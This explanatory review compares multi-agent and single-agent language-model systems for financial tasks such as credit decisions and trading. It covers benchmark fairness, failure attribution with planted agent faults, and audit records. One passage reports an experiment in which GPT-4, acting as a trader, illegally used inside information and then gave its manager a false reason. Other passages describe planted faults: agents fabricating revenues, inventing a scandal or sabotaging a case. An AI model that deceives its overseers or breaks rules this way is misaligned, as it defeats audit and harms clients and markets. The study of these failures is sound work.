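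The iteration limits were also unequal. The paper says the designs had the same maximum total number of iterations, but its appendix gives the single agent 10. The orchestrated team could run five rounds, with three workers taking up to three iterations each, for a total of 45 without counting the orchestrator.

This matters especially in finance, where each step can fetch another document. *Finance Agent v1.1*, a results page from Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, reports that models making more tool calls generally score higher. On a company-valuation question described in *Finance Agent v2*, also from Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.7 working alone took 12 turns, more than Kim and colleagues' limit of 10. Their single agents may have run out of steps on questions they could have answered with more.

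*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. A researcher who claims that a team's structure helps needs a single-agent baseline with at least as much of the chosen resource as the team. A baseline with no more than the team is enough to rule out a gain. The finance result doesn't meet the first requirement, because the single agent had 10 iterations and the team had 45. The team did better, but a single agent with 45 iterations might have closed some or all of the gap.

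### The "17-fold" error amplification

Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for unconnected agents, 7.8 for peer debate, 5.1 for the hybrid team and 4.4 for the orchestrated team. These factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, using the tokens in the agents' execution traces (logs of what each agent wrote and did). They do not count wrong answers, although The Decoder, a technology news site, described errors as compounding up to 17 times faster than with a single agent.

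The factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failed tasks. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have less than twice as many failures. Kim and colleagues separately define a task-level ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. From the average success rates, we calculate 1.18 for unconnected agents and 1.01 for the orchestrated team. In finance, the ratios are about 0.69 and 0.57, so both teams got more questions right than the single agent, including the unconnected agents, which had the 17.2 factor.

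The factor also predicts success poorly. In the paper's regression, which estimates how success varies with features of the model, task and team, the factor's main effect has a p-value of 0.658. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. One related term is significant (p = 0.022) and suggests that amplification does more harm on tasks where single agents already do well. Kim and colleagues assigned one factor to each design and used it for all six task sets, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the designs.

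In the paper's classification of errors, the orchestrated team failed to use a fact established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Numerical errors that build up through rounding or unit conversion fell less in that team, to 18.3% from a baseline of 20.9% to 24.1%. In the hybrid team they rose to 26.4%. An orchestrator may therefore be better at noticing that a worker left out a debt than that it calculated the debt wrongly. These rates cover all the tasks together, so the pattern may not hold for finance.

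### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They argue that a strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still uses part of the team's budget.

The threshold comes from two numbers in the regression. If z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

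0.040 − 0.236 × z.

This reaches zero at z = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. That seems slightly low, because the single agents average about 46% across the six task sets and a positive z puts the threshold above the average. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the threshold would be about 49%. The first coefficient is also imprecise. By our arithmetic, with the same standard deviation, its 95% interval alone would allow a threshold anywhere from about 40% to 59%.

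The evidence for a threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest in their summary. The coefficient of −0.236 has a p-value of 0.004 if every configuration is treated as independent. But configurations tested on the same task set are not independent, and there are only six task sets. When they allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. They call the saturation effect their most robust finding because the single agent's score was still a significant predictor by itself. That shows only that systems in general do better on tasks where single agents do better. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

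They also report that it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 cases on the two software and command-line task sets. We get the same figure, 15 out of 16, by comparing each single agent with the best of the four teams. This comparison favors the teams because each score comes from only 20 tasks. If all five designs were equally good and their results independent, the best of the four teams would beat the single agent about three times in four.

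When applied only to the orchestrated team, the rule was right in 12 of the 16 cases. In the other four, the model scored below 45% on its own but gained nothing from an orchestrator. In all seven cases where the model scored 45% or higher on its own, the orchestrated team did worse than the single model. The threshold was therefore more reliable for predicting when a team would do worse than when it would do better.

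The finance results may include an exception. OpenAI's single agents averaged 46.5%, just above the threshold, yet the orchestrated teams scored 79%. However, another passage in the paper gives the single agents' score as 39%, which would be below the threshold.

The fitted equation identified the best design in 87% of configurations held back from the original data. It was less accurate for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using only the web-browsing tasks. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best with all three, but an orchestrated or debating team was best each time.

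### Current scores on Finance Agent

Single models have become much better at answering financial questions since Kim and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on version 1.1 of the benchmark in May 2026. Version 2 is harder, with questions that draw on several documents and stricter limits on rounding. Vals AI reported in June that Gemini 3.5 Flash had the top score on version 2, 57.9%. LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2*, a page that tracks Vals AI's results, lists a top score of 65.4% in October.

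Taken literally, the 45% rule predicts that a team built on the best current model would do no better on this benchmark than that model alone. Vals AI runs each model by itself, with six tools and a two-hour limit, so its scores do not test this prediction.

The prediction also depends on how the benchmark is scored. The 57.9% includes partial credit for answers that get the essential facts right but miss other points. When an answer had to pass every check, all models scored below 46% in June, close to the threshold. The stricter score is more relevant to a lender that needs every figure in a report to be correct.

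Averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. In June, the best scores were above 70% for questions about earnings and for general analysis, but only about 23% for financial modelling (such as valuing a company from its projected cash flows) and for comparing past takeovers. The 45% rule suggests that a team might help with these last two categories. But both involve long chains of calculations, and Kim and colleagues' teams did worst on tasks whose steps had to follow a strict order. Only a direct test on these questions could show which finding matters more.

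### The data processing inequality

There is also a theoretical reason to expect one model to win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. The inequality is

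I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Rewriting the evidence can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.

Tran and Kiela then show that the lowest possible error rate from C is no higher than that from M. This is because, as in Liu, Kong and Pei's proof about digests, a single agent with the full context could write the messages itself, so it can at least match the team. It can do better if the messages left out something useful.

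An invented example shows how much information a summary can lose. Loan applicants fall into four equally large groups. A lender with the full file approves the first two groups and rejects the others. An agent then summarises each file by saying whether its two signs are both good, both bad or mixed.

| Applicants | Share who are good risks | Wrong decisions from the full file | Wrong decisions from the summary |
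|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debts | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Low income, low debts | 70% | 30% | 50% (both mixed groups together) |
| High income, high debts | 30% | 30% | 50% (both mixed groups together) |
| Low income, high debts | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 50% | 17.5% | 27.5% |

The summary is accurate, but it merges two groups that the lender should treat differently, and later agents cannot separate them without the file.

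The argument assumes that the single agent sees everything the team sees, that the team's messages come only from that material, and that the single agent makes the best possible use of the material. A team agent that phones the applicant's employer breaks the second assumption by adding new evidence. The comparison is fair again if the single agent can also make the call.

The third premise may not hold for long files. Tran and Kiela model this by replacing C with a degraded version, which represents what the model takes in after overlooking or confusing some of the text. The inequality does not determine whether that version contains more information than the team's messages. In the example, a single model that read the income but always missed the debts on page 90 would make the wrong decision 37.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the team that works from the summary.

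The inequality also doesn't account for computation. A model may need to reason at length before it can use a fact it has been given, and using several agents is one way to add more reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result and notes that it does not determine whether debate or repeated sampling performs better with the same number of tokens, so experiments are needed to compare them.

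### Equal-budget tests outside finance

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. The questions come from two general-knowledge sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and are not financial. All systems had the same budget for thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. The next table shows results for the two smallest budgets, averaged over four models and both question sets.

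| System | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Sequential team | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Specialists working in parallel | 36.3% | 36.5% |

Tran and Kiela disregard the 100-token results because the models produced no useful reasoning with so few tokens. They report that with larger budgets, the single agent was always either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 500 tokens, it led the closest teams by only one or two points on average. By our count, it beat the sequential team in five of the eight combinations of model and question set, tied in one and lost in two.

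The budgets were hard to enforce. Gemini's single calls showed much less reasoning than the budget allowed, while teams showed more because they made several calls. This may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's single agent scored 60% on FRAMES and two of its teams scored 66%. The budget also excludes prompts, so it does not count the extra tokens used when several agents read the same material. For a lender whose agents each read a long file, this repeated reading could be most of the cost.

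Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, counted model calls instead. Their team had a planner, an executor that took the actions and a critic, all running on the same small 7-billion-parameter model. Software improved the prompts by trial and error, with the same total number of calls for the team as for a single executor. They tested the team and the single executor on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on a simulated online shop.

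The team completed 103 of the 134 household tasks and the single agent completed 101 (our arithmetic from the published rates), a statistically indistinguishable result. In the shop, the team's average score was lower, at 0.185 against 0.245, but that difference could also be due to chance. The critic stepped in 163 times during the household tasks and never changed the executor's decision.

The "equal inference cost" in the title applies to the search for better prompts. When the finished systems did the household tasks, the team made 1.8 times as many calls as the single agent. It gained almost nothing from the extra computation, which strengthens the case against this team. However, the test is small, and we estimate that it cannot rule out an advantage of up to about seven points for the team. A critic running on a stronger model might also contribute more.

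Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined nine published studies, covering 516 team configurations. The teams scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single model answering once. They scored 4.2 points lower than a single model that gave several independent answers or had a matched budget, and failed to beat it in 74% of comparisons. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer, 53 no longer favoured the team when the single model could answer several times and combine the results.

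In one of the nine studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a simple vote among five independent answers. The debating agents had produced those five answers in their first round, so the team would have done better, with less computation, by stopping there and voting.

A vote of five may still be too small a comparison, because a debate costs more than its number of agents suggests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates the number of independent answers that use the same tokens as

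K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r,

where K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds and r the length of an answer as a share of prompt and answer together. For three agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), the result is 15. With a long company filing as the prompt, r is close to zero and the result is about nine.

The nine studies are not a representative sample. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose them partly without a formal search, six are sceptical audits of teams, and one supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. The synthesis also omits Kim and colleagues' finance results and uses only their software and command-line tasks, on which the orchestrated team averaged 4.2 points below the single agent. If finance alone were added, the team would average 6.6 points above the single agent, but if all the omitted task sets were added, it would average 1.6 points below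 (our arithmetic, with equal weight for each set). The average therefore depends heavily on which tasks a reviewer includes and is a poor guide to any particular financial job.

### Where a team could still win

**Parallel search.** An equal-token comparison ignores time. Three agents can read three sources at once, so a team may finish sooner even if it uses more tokens. A trader with ten minutes to respond to an announcement could reasonably accept the extra token use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording time separately from tokens, money and tool calls. Some evidence also suggests that teams help newer models search. In Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, the best team scored 14 points higher than the single agent with each of the two Gemini 3 models, and three points higher with GPT-5.2. As before, each team score is the best of four designs, and the step limits may have favoured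 the teams.

**Separate tools.** A credit team might give one agent access to a credit bureau and another a program for reading accounts, so that neither has to choose among dozens of tools. Kim and colleagues gave all their designs the same tools, so they did not test this. They conclude that teams cope badly with tool-heavy tasks, but the effect is not significant once they allow for having only six task sets (p = 0.205). The orchestrated team lost less than one point on office work, with 16 tools, and nearly seven on command-line tasks, with two. If a team has a tool that the single agent lacks, the comparison measures the value of the tool.

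Financial files are often long enough to meet the condition under which Tran and Kiela's argument allows a team to beat a single model. An annual report can exceed 180,000 tokens, and a model may overlook a footnote in the middle. A designer could give each section to a different agent and have another agent combine the findings. Kulkarni and Kulkarni's benchmark could have tested this approach if it had included a single model reading the whole filing.

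Dividing the evidence is risky when one model could have read it all. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five agents had to choose the best of four candidates, and each saw only some of the relevant facts. They debated using about 23,600 tokens and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The agents failed mainly because they did not share what they knew. All five agents mentioned every fact unique to them in only 6% of cases. The experiment used a small model and an artificial puzzle, and stronger models may share information better.

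Mixing models should help if their errors are less correlated, as the arithmetic for two readers suggests, but the gains so far are small. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, pairing a Llama model with a Qwen model made errors less alike but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web browsing. Mixed debating teams scored two points higher on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed orchestrated teams scored 12.6 points lower. Nearly all these teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the results provide little evidence about combining equally good models from different companies.

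In their mixed teams, Kim and colleagues tried three pairs of strong and weak models both ways round. Each time, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored two to five points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. Differences that small could be chance with 100 questions, but they are what one would expect if an orchestrator can't recover facts its workers missed. For a credit team, that would mean using the strongest model to read the applicant's documents and a cheaper one to manage the work.

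## Finding the layer where a wrong decision began

When a team of agents approves a loan it should have refused, the error may have begun several handoffs before the decision agent. Suppose the extractor produced an income of $6,000 that was not in the applicant's documents, the risk agent calculated correctly from that figure, and the decision agent followed the lender's policy. Rewriting the decision agent's instructions would not fix the error. To find it, a reviewer has to work backwards from the decision, checking what each agent received and passed on.

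### The earliest decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal test for the source of a failure. A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run succeeds when that step is replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. When a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest is the source.

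In the loan example, the extractor is the source because correcting its figure turns the approval into a refusal. If the team also had a checker that saw the payslip but failed to catch the false figure, correcting the checker would also have prevented the wrong approval, yet under the rule only the extractor counts as the source. The lender needs to know about both, since the checker may well miss the next invented income. *DeFA* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty for a newer benchmark, where some failures have more than one acceptable answer.

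Zhang and colleagues applied their test to 184 failed runs by 127 agent teams answering general questions, and named the collection Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure by our calculation. They were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then tested three ways of having a language model do the same job. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in 14.2%. Most of the teams had two to four agents, so picking an agent at random would be right 25% to 50% of the time.

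Naming the agent responsible for an error is easier than naming the step, because one agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer can choose the wrong step and still blame the right agent. The step matters more to a lender, who can correct a misreading of page 3 but has to doubt every figure in the file if all they know is that the extractor made a mistake.

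Newer models have improved only slightly on the step score. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read logs step by step and found the right step 16% to 32% of the time, depending on which part of Who&When or a similar benchmark it was given.

### Six faults planted in a trading team

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to finance. Its benchmark, BLAME, has 102 sessions of the twelve-agent TradingAgents team, each with one planted fault. There are six faults, with 17 sessions for each. A reviewer has to identify the faulty component from 15 candidates: the twelve agents, the system's memory, its workflow and its data feeds.

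The researchers compared an outside judge, a single model call that read the whole session, with a review by the team itself. In the team review, each agent read the part of the session it had been involved in, wrote an assessment of its own work and the other agents', and voted privately on which components to blame. It could name several or none. Software then identified the component with the most votes.

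The next table shows how many of the 17 sessions each reviewer got right, with the judge's result first and the result of the private votes second.

| Planted fault | Layer | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical analyst reports a falling trend in a rising stock | Analysts | 11, 17 | 0, 17 | 2, 17 |
| Fundamentals analyst fabricates revenues and margins | Analysts | 16, 17 | 17, 17 | 16, 0 |
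| News analyst invents a corporate scandal | Analysts | 16, 17 | 0, 13 | 8, 17 |
| Bull researcher undermines the case for buying | Researchers | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Cautious risk debater argues for maximum exposure | Risk debate | 8, 17 | 0, 17 | 1, 17 |
| Risk manager ignores the debaters' agreed caution | Final decision | 2, 17 | 17, 17 | 14, 17 |
| **All faults** | | **53.9%, 85.3%** | **33.3%, 83.3%** | **40.2%, 66.7%** |

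With the three models' results combined, the votes identified every fault in the risk debate, compared with 18% for the judges. The votes also identified every fault in the final decision, compared with 65% for the judges, and 86% of the analysts' faults, compared with 56% (our arithmetic).

Almost no reviewer identified the bull researcher as the source of the wrong decision. Its report admitted the company's strengths and then played them down, which a reader could mistake for ordinary caution. Reviewers can check an invented scandal against the news record, but they have no similar record for exposing a weak argument. A credit team would have the same trouble spotting an error of judgement by its risk agent.

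The judges' high scores on fabricated revenues may be partly luck. In every session, a data feed also supplied company results from the future. This was harmless, but it made the judges suspect the fundamentals analyst whether or not that analyst was at fault.

### Private votes and shared suspicions

The June version of *POIROT* credited its results partly to a stage in which the agents questioned one another. For the November revision, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested each stage separately and found that discussion made the trading team's verdicts worse.

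| What the agents had before voting | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Tokens per session, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own part of the log | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.3% | 270,000 |
| The log and their own assessment | 85.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 583,000 |
| Every agent's assessment | 36.3% | 34.3% | 53.9% | 749,000 |
| Every assessment, then questions to colleagues | 66.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 3,320,000 |

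(We calculated some of these accuracies from the published results for each fault.)

Writing an assessment helped the two GPT-OSS models because it made their agents more selective. Without one, a GPT-OSS 20B agent blamed 7.6 of the 15 components on average. After writing one, 55% of the agents blamed no component, and most of the others named only one. About 31% of all votes, or fewer than four in twelve, named exactly the component at fault. That component still usually won the vote because the wrong votes were few and scattered.

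Sharing the assessments removed this advantage. Suppose the risk manager is at fault, and four agents privately accuse it, one accuses the fundamentals analyst, and seven accuse nobody. The risk manager correctly receives the most votes, four to one. All twelve agents then read one another's assessments, most of which mention the data from the future. The four keep their accusation but add the fundamentals analyst, and six of the seven who had accused nobody now accuse the analyst too. The analyst now leads the risk manager by eleven votes to four.

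The real votes changed in much the same way. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes gained an innocent component after sharing, and 40% had previously been blank. Its committee mostly settled on the technical analyst, while DeepSeek's settled on the fundamentals analyst. With each of these models, sharing made about half of the 102 verdicts wrong and corrected at most one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to an informational cascade, in which people follow the crowd and ignore their private information. Here, however, the agents kept their own suspect and added the crowd's, so each vote still looked partly right.

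Having agents question their colleagues broke up the false consensus but did not restore the original judgements. This was by far the most expensive stage, because each question required resending an agent's full record of the session.

The size of the fall in accuracy depends on the oddity in the data feed. On Who&When, which has no such distraction, sharing changed accuracy by no more than about three points in either direction. But real sessions contain harmless oddities, so a lender that asks its agents to explain a bad loan should collect their answers before letting them confer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also suggest asking each agent for a single root cause and leaving out the list of components that several agents suspected, but they have tested neither remedy.

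### How fair the comparison was

Each trading session had exactly one agent at fault, and the software that counted the votes was built to return one name. The judge was not told this. Its instructions referred to "component(s)" and let it name any number of them, but an answer that named the right agent plus another one counted as wrong. By that standard, a single DeepSeek agent's private vote was right 35% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the DeepSeek judge. Some of the team's lead therefore comes from the counting rule. Asking the judge for exactly one name would show how much.

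The private votes also used 14 to 23 times as many tokens as the judge, which made one call. Running the judge a dozen times and counting its answers would have been a fairer baseline, as it was for Liu's credit memos. The judge's errors probably didn't come from a full context window, because its call used only 21,000 to 40,000 tokens on average.

The 102 sessions are also less varied than their number suggests. In 15 of the 18 combinations of fault and model, the private votes were right either every time or never, so the 17 sessions for each fault are almost like one session repeated. If we count by fault instead of by session, DeepSeek's votes beat its judge on five faults and tied on the sixth. We calculate that a result this one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The published test gives a probability below 0.1% because it treats the sessions as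 independent.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues do not measure whether the planted faults changed the trade. They tell the judge that a fault led to "an incorrect trading decision", but the agents might have made the same trade without it. If the cautious debater argued for maximum exposure and the risk manager ignored the argument, the debater broke its role without affecting the outcome. BLAME tests whether a reviewer can spot a misbehaving agent, while Who&When tests whether it can identify the mistake that caused the failure. Rerunning each BLAME session without the fault would test whether the fault changed the trade.

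Every trading session contained a fault, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate, which is how often the method blames an agent that made no mistake. A reviewer that investigates each losing trade needs this rate because the team will often have done nothing wrong.

Real failures can also have several sources. BLAME's second setting, a simulated medical team that plans rehabilitation for children, includes sessions with two or five faults. DeepSeek's private votes identified the culprit in 86% of sessions with one fault and all the culprits in 52% of sessions with two or five (our arithmetic).

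### Records that let a reviewer replay a decision

All these methods depend on the records the system saved. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record in their survey of trading agents and rank them by how often published studies keep them. The next table applies five of these kinds to the loan with the invented income.

| Record | What it would show | Rank among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | The payslip the extractor had, and when it arrived | 2nd |
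| Model version and settings | Whether a later rerun uses the same system | 3rd |
| Messages between agents | Where $4,000 became $6,000 | 4th |
| Memory and its changes | Whether the false income was stored and used again | 6th |
| Replay on identical inputs | Whether the approval would happen again | 10th |

The agent's own explanation is the most common record of a decision and also the least reliable. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure and received inside information about a company. In most runs the model illegally traded on the information, then usually gave its manager a different reason. An auditor who relied on its report would have been misled about why it made the trade.

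A reviewer can use the other records to apply Zhang and colleagues' definition directly. The reviewer restores the saved inputs, replaces the extractor's $6,000 with $4,000, and reruns only the later agents. If the team now refuses the loan, the extractor's error was decisive. If it still approves, the reviewer repeats the test on the risk agent's report. *AgenTracer* uses such replays, along with planted faults, to label failed runs automatically.

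One replay isn't enough, because a model may change its answer by chance. Ren and colleagues cite a study that reran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. Leading models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable, but only 20% to 42% accurate. Suppose a team repeats its approvals 80% of the time. If the income made no difference, a single replay with the corrected income would still produce a refusal one time in five. Three refusals in three replays would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the team repeated its approvals only half the time, three refusals would happen by chance 12.5% of the time, so the reviewer would need more replays.

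Replays also fail if the system has changed. Companies that host models update them without notice, so the version that approved the loan in March may be unavailable by June. Memory causes a similar problem, since a replay that starts from today's memory gives the agents different information from what they had in March.

A reviewer also has to search forwards from the error. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which a false headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA enters an agent's memory on day 1 and leads to purchases on days 3 and 5, with an unrelated bond trade on day 4. If each order is linked to the beliefs behind it, the reviewer can find both purchases and leave the bond trade alone. None of the studies in the survey tests whether a reviewer could do this.

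Ren and colleagues consider five records essential for reconstructing a decision: the time-stamped inputs, the reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human approval or override. No study keeps more than three of these, and many keep none of the ten records coded. One person did the coding, often from a summary instead of the full paper, so the exact counts may change.

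Even a study that kept all five might not reveal which layer went wrong, because the list leaves out messages between agents and changes to memory. Ren and colleagues separately recommend keeping both for teams of agents, with links from each belief to the agent that formed it and to the orders based on it.

The records must also be safe from alteration, because a log that an agent can rewrite is no more reliable than the agent's own explanation. American securities brokers must keep electronic records either in storage that cannot be overwritten or with an audit trail that can recreate anything changed or deleted. According to Ren and colleagues, those rules cover the firm's books but do not settle whether it must also keep an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning.

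### US guidance on model risk

Banks already have procedures for checking the models they use. From 2011, the main American standard was SR 11-7. Under this guidance, staff independent of a model's developers examined its logic, monitored it in use and compared its outputs with actual outcomes. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued matching guidance in Bulletin 2026-13.

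Ren and colleagues report that the new guidance describes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving and excludes both, so it would not cover a team such as MASCA. A bank is still responsible for such a team's decisions, but must oversee them under its wider risk rules. By contrast, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applies its model-risk principles to every model that informs business decisions, including AI, and Canada's guideline will explicitly cover AI from May 2027.

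None of the supervisory texts in the survey prescribes a format for agents' records or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decision.
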